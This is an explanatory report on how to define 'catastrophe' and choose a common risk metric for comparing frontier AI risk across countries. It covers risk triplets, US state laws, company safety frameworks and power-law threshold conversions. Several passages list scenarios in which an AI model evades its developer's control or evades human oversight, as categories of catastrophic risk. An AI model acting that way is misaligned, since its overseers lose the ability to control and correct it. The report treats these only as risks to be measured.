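# Defining catastrophe and choosing a risk metric for comparing frontier AI risk across countries

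## What must two countries fix before their AI risk figures can be compared?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many researchers and officials fear that these models could cause or worsen a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon or by acting outside their operators' control. A risk estimate expresses this danger as the probability that a defined harm will occur, for a stated exposure and period. If several governments published estimates for the same harm, exposure and period, they could see where the danger is greatest and negotiate common limits. Estimates that differ in any of these can't be compared directly.

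Suppose that two states, A and B, each announce that "the risk of AI catastrophe is 1%". Neither has specified the event that has this probability, so nobody can tell from the figures which state faces more danger. A's officials may have estimated how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack kills 50 people, and B's officials how likely it is that one kills a million. A may also have assessed a single new model, while B assessed every model that anyone will release over ten years.

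### What a risk figure contains

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

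R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hypothetical AI risk has three mutually exclusive scenarios over the same period: 100 people die (0.9% probability), 10,000 die (0.09%), or a million die (0.01%). Kaplan and Garrick sort scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which gives the chance of a loss at least as large as the one in each scenario. Here that chance is 0.01% for a million deaths, 0.1% for 10,000 or more, and 1% for 100 or more. A country facing this risk could truthfully publish any of these three numbers.

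A common shortcut multiplies probability by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, points out that the result has a unit, such as euros per year, which makes it more informative than a bare percentage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the shortcut because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. A 10% chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both multiply out to 10 deaths, but no government would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick thought even one curve of probability against damage was too little. Estimators are unsure where the curve lies, so a full answer needs a family of curves. Governments will probably keep publishing single numbers anyway, so they at least have to read them off at the same point on the curve.

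The 1% is also a degree of confidence, since nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to count a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, which they calibrate with a lottery. On their scale, 1% is the confidence you would have of drawing number 10 or lower, blindfolded, from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. So A and B may honestly arrive at different figures because they know different things, or because one of them has better defences. A comparison should reveal these differences, which mismatched definitions would hide.

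International standards offer two definitions of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines it by combining how likely harm is with how severe it would be. The newer management standard ISO 31000, whose definition the EU Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry reproduces, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive or negative. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for AI. They argue that ISO 31000 deals mainly with risks to an organisation's own goals, whereas the risks of advanced AI fall on society. That seems right for national figures, since a probability of mass death should not include the economic gains a country hopes for from AI. But Guide 51 sets no minimum size for harm, which it defines to include injury and damage to health, property and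 the environment.

### Estimates, limits and capabilities

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Guide 51 uses a similar term, "tolerable risk", for the level of risk people accept in a given context based on society's current values. Two states can agree on an estimate and still set different thresholds because one is more willing to accept risk. When a minister cites "a 1% risk", listeners need to know whether 1% is the state's estimate or its threshold.

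The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, cites aviation as a field where risk thresholds work. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum considers this much harder for AI because historical data is lacking and models may fail in new ways.

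AI companies have mostly turned instead to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards whatever the estimated probability of harm. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that ability directly. In February 2025, the Forum reported that capability thresholds were the most common type of threshold in companies' safety frameworks.

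Governments can't compare risk by comparing capabilities alone, even though officials can, for now, defend a claim about what a model can do far better than a claim about how likely it is to lead to a disaster. Touzet and colleagues object that capabilities are only sources of risk. A capability score is an input to a risk model, and decision-makers need that model to estimate likelihood and harm. Kaplan and Garrick made the same distinction with the ocean, which is equally hazardous to everyone, though crossing it is far riskier in a rowboat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, if the same AI model were available in a country with good disease surveillance and a country with almost none, both governments would report the same capability finding while their populations faced different risks.

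### The items that have to match

The scope of a risk figure covers what counts, where and when. For AI, the unit over which risk is counted also matters, because developers release models one after another. A complete risk statement needs seven items.

1. Kind of harm. A state may count deaths, serious injuries, money or environmental damage, and if it counts more than one it has to say how they combine. "Deaths or financial loss" admits more events than "deaths and financial loss".
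2. Size. The catastrophe threshold is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe.
3. One event or a total. Under a single-incident rule, a loss counts only if one event causes all of it. Without that rule, a hundred small attacks can add up to a catastrophe.
4. Territory. A state may count victims within its borders or victims anywhere, and it may look at models built at home or at any model its residents can use.
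5. Exposure unit. This is what the risk is counted per, such as one model, one deployment or one year.
6. Time horizon. The harm has to occur within this period to be counted.
7. Causes in scope. Someone has to decide which routes from AI to disaster belong in the figure.

States could easily overlook the last of these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six commonly discussed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (counted as one), offensive cyber operations, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. A government that has studied only weapons and hacking will tend to publish a lower figure than one that has studied all six, even if both assess the same models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce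 catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), defines a major AI-enabled terror event by a minimum of deaths, injuries or damage that he and his co-authors took from frontier AI laws. Because their subject is terrorism, an accident of the same size would fall outside the definition.

The list of scenarios will also leave out those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" category to the list and giving it a probability like the rest. If A includes this category and B doesn't, their totals will differ for a reason unrelated to their models.

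The two countries must also use the same baseline. People can make biological weapons and break into computers without AI, so a figure might include all such harm in which AI plays some part, or only the harm that AI adds. It might also measure risk before or after safeguards are applied.

Kaplan and Garrick reprint an old table that shows how specific a complete risk statement can be. The table, from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a given number of people will receive at least a given dose of radiation. The exposure unit is one train shipment of 1,000 miles. The harm is a whole-body dose from gross fission products that an accident releases and that settle on the ground. The probability that 1,000 or more people will receive a dose of 1,000 mr (the table's unit of dose) or more is about 2.6 in a million. Another railway could dispute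 that number knowing which exposure, harm and thresholds it refers to.

An equivalent statement for AI might read: "We estimate a 1% probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, a single incident that would not have happened without a frontier AI model kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world. This estimate covers all such models and any cause, and takes into account the safeguards now in place." These values are illustrative, and a state could choose others, but country B could now answer the same question as country A.

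### Figures already in circulation

Many figures in public debate about AI risk lack most of these items. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no time period in its headline. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade" in its opening summary and "within the next decade" in its body. The first period ends about three or four years after Hubinger's estimate, and the second ends ten years after it.

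The harm being estimated also varies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials gave at least a 10% chance to humans losing control of AI. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, reported warnings of "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization". These similar figures refer to different events. Humans might lose control of an AI system without anyone dying, and civilisation could end with many survivors. Extinction would certainly end civilisation, so anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give the end of civilisation at least 10%, and presumably more.

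### What governments promised in Seoul

Governments have already agreed to do work that requires a common measure. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a statement (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and they wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. They also named capabilities that could pose severe risks, including helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as a first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds".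 China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, made a parallel promise, and more organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to define the thresholds with input from their home governments, as appropriate.

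Neither the ministers nor the companies attached numbers to "severe" or "intolerable". The companies could define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment context, so a company could keep its promise without estimating a probability. The two groups also used different baselines. The ministers wrote about risk in the absence of mitigations, while the companies agreed to check the residual risk, which remains once mitigations are in place. Risk figures for the same model could therefore differ greatly depending on which wording they followed.

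There was still no agreed vocabulary for risk thresholds when experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries met at the summit in France. In its account of their session, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the terms in its table of threshold types have no universally accepted definition.

Loose terms also make it easier to understate risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a survey of experts, lists as one challenge that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A government that wants its own AI industry to grow has a similar motive. If "catastrophe" is undefined, that government could pick the definition that yields the smallest number without falsifying anything.

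### No official figure to compare yet

A short search found no official national estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. The UK has part of what it would need to produce one. Its National Risk Register scores threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks by likelihood and impact on a common matrix. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), said that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. The government examines such medium- and long-term risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (UK government, 2025). Listing AI there acknowledges a risk but does not give its probability. The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026) is the first place to check for a change.

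The officials in DiMolfetta's survey gave personal views that do not commit their governments. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, urges Washington to run an official exercise to estimate what the most severe AI risks would cost, modelled on a federal exercise that makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such an exercise would need a written scenario and a defined loss before anyone could estimate the cost.

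No state has published an official figure yet, so officials can settle the seven items and the baseline without knowing which country the choice will make look safer. Once A has told its voters that the risk is 1%, it will be reluctant to adopt a definition under which the same risk is 5%.

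## How large a loss counts as a catastrophe in AI laws and company policies?

Countries that want a common catastrophe threshold can choose from several already in use, but these differ widely. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's safety policy refers to thousands of people. Some researchers who study global risks reserve the word "catastrophe" for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people, or roughly 16 million times the number in the state laws.

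### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and two other states have since copied its definition. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a large loss. The loss has to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. It has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

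- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable it is.

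California's definition also excludes risk from information that people could find publicly in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model, harm to which the model made no material contribution, and lawful activity of the US federal government. The last exclusion could matter a great deal when comparing risk between countries. If a lawful American military operation used a frontier model and killed thousands of people, the definition would exclude those deaths, but the country attacked would surely want to count them.

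California's threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though people often describe it as 50 deaths. An accident that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody is large enough, but an attack that kills exactly 50, injures no one else and does little damage is not, because the total must exceed 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, also omits injuries from its summary, which refers to "more than 100 deaths", though the definition it then gives includes them. If one state's officials worked from the summary and another's from the definition, they would count different events under the same law.

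As that analysis shows, the July draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the money limit was already $1 billion. The draft was otherwise broader, because the loss could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and a model only had to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill again, the number had fallen to 50 and the bill no longer included the wider wording about schemes. A cyberattack now counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

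The enacted law has a lower death threshold than the July draft, but it probably excludes some attacks that the draft would have covered. Suppose that criminals use a model to help them shut down a hospital network, and 120 patients die. The draft would have covered that attack, but the enacted law probably doesn't, because people directed it, even though the death toll is more than twice the new threshold.

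The original version of New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and defined it as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, as Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official text, New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and matches California's definition almost word for word. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

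Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states.

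None of the three definitions includes a probability. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a developer can't tell from those words whether a 0.01% chance of 51 deaths is material. The definitions also give no period within which the loss must happen. The three states agree on the size of a catastrophe, but if each published a figure for the same model's catastrophic risk, the figures could cover different periods.

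### What companies call severe

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI and quoted the wording some of them use for the worst outcomes.

OpenAI uses "severe harm" for an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold for deaths and injuries is about 40 times California's. Its threshold for economic damage is at least 200 times California's. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe in California but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, so California law requires the company to consider smaller losses than its own policy does.

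xAI comes much closer to the state laws. Its policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The numbers resemble the July draft of SB 53, but xAI's wording mentions only deaths. It also applies only to misuse. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI did not define how much risk it would tolerate from loss of control.

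Google DeepMind gives no number. Its framework links certain model abilities to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, but doesn't say how many victims or dollars make the damage "widespread".

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used numbers similar to OpenAI's. Its examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an AI model had to cause directly and which would not have happened without it. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone using a company's definition should check the version and date.

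### Definitions in words

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk", not "catastrophe", as its central term for powerful general-purpose models. The term covers risks that are tied to the most capable of these models and whose effects can spread at scale. These effects include a significant impact on the EU market and harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. Widespread violations of fundamental rights could qualify even if nobody died or was seriously injured. Under the California law, such an event would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

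The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks. They may express these estimates in words, scores or numbers, and they define their own risk tiers. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories submit their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office. European officials will therefore read company definitions of catastrophe that range from about 100 deaths to thousands, and some that give no number.

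A comparison between countries also needs China's definitions. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, begins to sort AI risks into grades. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Chinese and Californian estimates can't be compared until the two sides work out what loss, if any, corresponds to the top grade or to a red line.

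### Catastrophe on a global scale

Scholars of global risk use much higher thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not count as a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. They deliberately set no exact cutoff between these points. An event that barely meets the California threshold would be too small to count under their definition, as would many that meet OpenAI's.

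*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills about a tenth of the world's population or has a comparable impact. Human extinction is a higher threshold. Philosophers also use the wider term "existential risk", which covers both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never end might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so even the most extreme definition can't always be expressed as a number of deaths.

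The US Congress also took a global view in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. An American official who reports a "catastrophic" AI risk could therefore mean 51 injured people under state law or damage to civilisation under federal law.

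The table compares the definitions. Its second-to-last column shows whether each text states how likely the loss must be or by when it must happen.

| Definition | Date | Key wording | People | Money | Probability or period | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, draft | July 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 100 people" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no period | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
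| California SB 53, enacted | 29 September 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no period | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Before the 2026 amendment | "death or serious injury of 100 or more people" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | None in the definition of the harm | Cooley |
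| New York RAISE Act, amended | 27 March 2026 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no period | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no period | Illinois General Assembly |
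| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 2024 | "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" | No number | No sum | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable"; no period | Article 3 of the Act |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Version assessed in 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No accepted probability | Stelling and colleagues |
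| xAI, misuse only | Version assessed in 2025 | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | No accepted probability | Stelling and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | Version assessed in 2025 | "heightened risk of severe harm" | No number | No sum | "Heightened", undefined | Stelling and colleagues |
| Anthropic, first policy | September 2023 | "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition | The policy |
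| Bostrom and Ćirković | 2008 | "10 million fatalities or 10 trillion dollars worth of economic loss" | 10 million killed; vague below that | $10 trillion; vague below that | None; defines the event only | Their book |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 2016 | A tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact | About 800 million killed at today's population | No sum | None; defines the event only | Their report |

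### Why the numbers differ so much

These definitions serve different purposes. The one in California's SB 53 determines which risks companies must write about. Under the law, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments of those risks whenever it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These duties require companies to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, but do not forbid them to release a model that poses one.

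A low threshold makes sense for a law that requires companies to file reports, because some unnecessary reports are better than the risk that officials hear nothing about a model that could help someone kill 300 people.

SB 53 sets an even lower threshold for reporting harm that has already happened. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that injures even one person. Illinois gives them 72 hours. The EU AI Act likewise treats one death as enough for a "serious incident". Officials want to learn from small accidents before a large one occurs, so they need reports well before an accident has more than 50 victims.

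The legislative history fits this explanation fairly well. The original RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, as Cooley notes, focuses on transparency and reporting instead, and its casualty threshold dropped from 100 to 50. California's threshold also fell between July and September 2025, while legislators removed the requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators may find it easier to set a low threshold when the law places lighter burdens on the developers it covers.

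SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, fits this pattern less well. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, yet its damage threshold for most such harms was only $500 million, half the later figure of $1 billion. It referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. A law's purpose influences its threshold, but politics and drafting habits must also affect it.

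Companies have a reason to set a higher threshold for catastrophe, because their definitions can lead to expensive action. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its critical capability thresholds if safeguards are insufficient. Few companies would promise that for every risk of 51 injuries, since many ordinary technologies carry such a risk. xAI sets a much lower threshold and promises less, saying it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is what you'd expect if companies offset a lower threshold with a weaker commitment.

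Another possible explanation is that a company that writes its own definition can exclude inconvenient risks by raising the loss threshold. The public frameworks don't include enough of the reasoning to tell whether any company has done this.

Researchers who rank global risks need a high threshold because they want to compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and to direct attention to dangers that could overwhelm the whole world. A threshold of 50 deaths would add many factory fires and ferry accidents to their list. People who care most about extinction use an even higher threshold because they count the generations who would never be born, as well as everyone alive at the time.

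A national risk estimate has a different purpose, which is to show citizens and other governments how much danger there is. States that adopt the 50-person threshold because it is already in law would be describing national danger with a number meant for deciding what companies report. This has already started in research, where Casper et al. took their minimum for a major AI-enabled terror event from frontier AI laws. Their choice is defensible because it ties their work to a definition that developers must apply anyway, but most people who hear "AI catastrophe" will imagine something much worse than 51 injuries.

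### Numbers without reasons

I would expect a number that determines a company's legal duties to come with an explanation.

The public record of SB 53 contains little explanation of why the bill's threshold changed from 100 people to 50. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The list does not include the change in threshold, which taken alone widens the bill.

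New York and Illinois then copied the number. All three states took it from the same template, so their agreement isn't independent support for it. California may not revisit the number, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Illinois leaves more room for change, since its emergency management agency must include any recommended changes to the Act in a report due each year from 2029.

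Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about companies, with more evidence. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. They think companies should state this as both a probability and a severity of harm. On these criteria, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

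OpenAI lost marks because its framework describes how bad severe harm is but leaves unclear what probability of it the company would accept. OpenAI might tolerate a 1% chance of thousands of deaths, or only a one-in-a-million chance. The other companies also leave this unclear. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", but Stelling and colleagues could not see how it connects the result to particular risk scenarios.

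No company documented how it set its tolerance. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input and on justifying departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind got 10% on outside guidance for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also adapted their criteria from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others. Campos co-wrote the assessment too, so SaferAI's researchers are partly marking companies against their own proposal. Requiring companies to multiply severity by probability is also debatable, because Kaplan and Garrick objected to that shortcut and a company could reasonably state the two numbers separately. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated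 an acceptable probability of severe harm, and their central finding doesn't depend on how one would combine the numbers.

Defenders of the existing thresholds can reply that any number is partly arbitrary, since no argument could show that 50 is right and 60 is wrong. This reply is quite good for a reporting law, because companies mainly need a clear rule and benefit if three states share one. A shared number would also make national estimates comparable, even if nobody could prove it was the best choice.

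The reply works less well for company policies. A company uses its threshold partly to decide which dangers to spend money on, and the people at risk have no say in where it is set. A company that sets the threshold at thousands of deaths rather than hundreds should be able to explain what it does about an attack that kills 900.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies recently had a chance to agree on how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a joint text on AI safety, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish news report. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed it. The French presidency published the text as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch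 government published it as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Sabah lists three commitments: a common approach to evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, accountability for everyone involved in AI, and more information-sharing with early warning systems. Its summary doesn't specify a size of loss. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks effective enforcement.

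If the common approach is to include risk estimates, the signatories will need a catastrophe threshold. OpenAI would bring to that discussion a definition that starts at thousands of people, and it will also have to apply the 50-person definition in American state law. The United States and China were not among the six governments that signed in November, but the text remains open to others.

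## How much does the probability change when the threshold moves?

Raising the catastrophe threshold from 50 deaths to a million might divide the probability of catastrophe by about 140, divide it by a million, or barely change it. The size of the change depends on how much rarer large disasters are than small ones. Data on this exist for terrorism and war, but almost none exist for AI.

### From a list of disasters to a curve

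An exceedance probability is the probability that a loss is larger than a given size. An F-N curve expresses the same information in yearly frequencies. Suppose a country has recorded its industrial accidents for 100 years. Forty killed at least 10 people, eight killed at least 50, and one killed at least 1,000. Dividing by 100 gives frequencies of 0.4, 0.08 and 0.01 a year. The curve plots these frequencies (F) against the number of deaths (N), usually on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. As N grows, the curve can fall or stay flat but not rise, because an accident that kills at least 1,000 people is also counted among those that kill at least 50.

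AI has no such record, so the points have to come from risk models or experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" went up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. Adding up the probabilities from the most severe level down gives a rough exceedance curve with points near 1, 100 and a million.

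A single "risk of catastrophe" figure is one point on such a curve. Suppose states A and B agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people in one incident over the next ten years, and a 0.05% chance of killing more than 1,000. If A reports the first figure and B the second, A looks 20 times as dangerous as B, even though the two governments agree on both estimates.

### Converting with a power law

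If A and B want to convert one figure into the other, they need to know the shape of the curve between the two thresholds. The simplest candidate is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x deaths is proportional to x to the power minus a:

P(X > x) = C × x^(−a)

C sets the height of the curve and a sets how steeply it falls. The curve is a straight line with slope −a on logarithmic axes. Raising the threshold from x₁ to x₂ divides the probability by (x₂/x₁)^a, whatever the value of C. Moving from 50 to 1,000 deaths raises the threshold 20-fold, so with a = 0.5 the probability is divided by the square root of 20, or about 4.5.

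| Exponent a | Fall from 50 to 1,000 deaths | Fall from 50 to 1 million deaths | A 1% risk at 50 deaths becomes, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 141-fold | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 20-fold | 20,000-fold | 1 in 2 million |
| 1.4 | 66-fold | about a million-fold | about 1 in 105 million |

The earlier three-scenario example of Kaplan and Garrick's method has an exponent of 0.5, because each hundredfold rise in deaths makes the event ten times less likely.

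The exponent also determines which disasters account for most of the expected harm. If a = 1, disasters that kill between 100 and 1,000 people contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on up the scale. If a = 0.5, each tenfold band contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the band below it, so nearly all the expected harm comes from the largest possible disasters. (With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected harm would be infinite if the world's population didn't limit the size of a disaster.) If a = 1.4, each band contributes only about 40% as much as the one below. Two countries with the same 1% probability at the 50-death threshold could therefore face very different expected losses.

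The conversion applies strictly to frequencies, and to probabilities only when they are small. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of at least one attack with more than 50 deaths over some period. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, it should expect about 2.3 such attacks. With a = 1, it should expect a twentieth as many attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, or about 0.115. The probability of at least one is then 10.9%, whereas dividing 90% by 20 would give 4.5%.

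### Exponents from terrorist attacks and wars

According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), Richardson showed in 1948 that the frequency of both wars and small-scale killings falls as an inverse power of the number of casualties. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found a similar pattern in terrorism, where the conventional view had been that the largest attacks were outliers, different in kind from those that kill a few people.

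Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether 9/11 was a statistical fluke, using data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the 9/11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and fitted a curve to the rest. The largest remaining attack, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people. They still estimated an 11% to 35% chance, depending on the type of curve, that at least one attack in those 40 years would be as deadly as 9/11, and concluded that 9/11 was not a fluke.

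Their exponent for attacks with at least 10 deaths is 2.4 ± 0.1. This is the density exponent, which describes how common attacks of exactly a given size are. The exceedance exponent is always one lower, so a = 1.4. Mistakenly using 2.4 in the conversion formula would give a fall of about 1,300-fold from 50 to 1,000 deaths instead of 66-fold.

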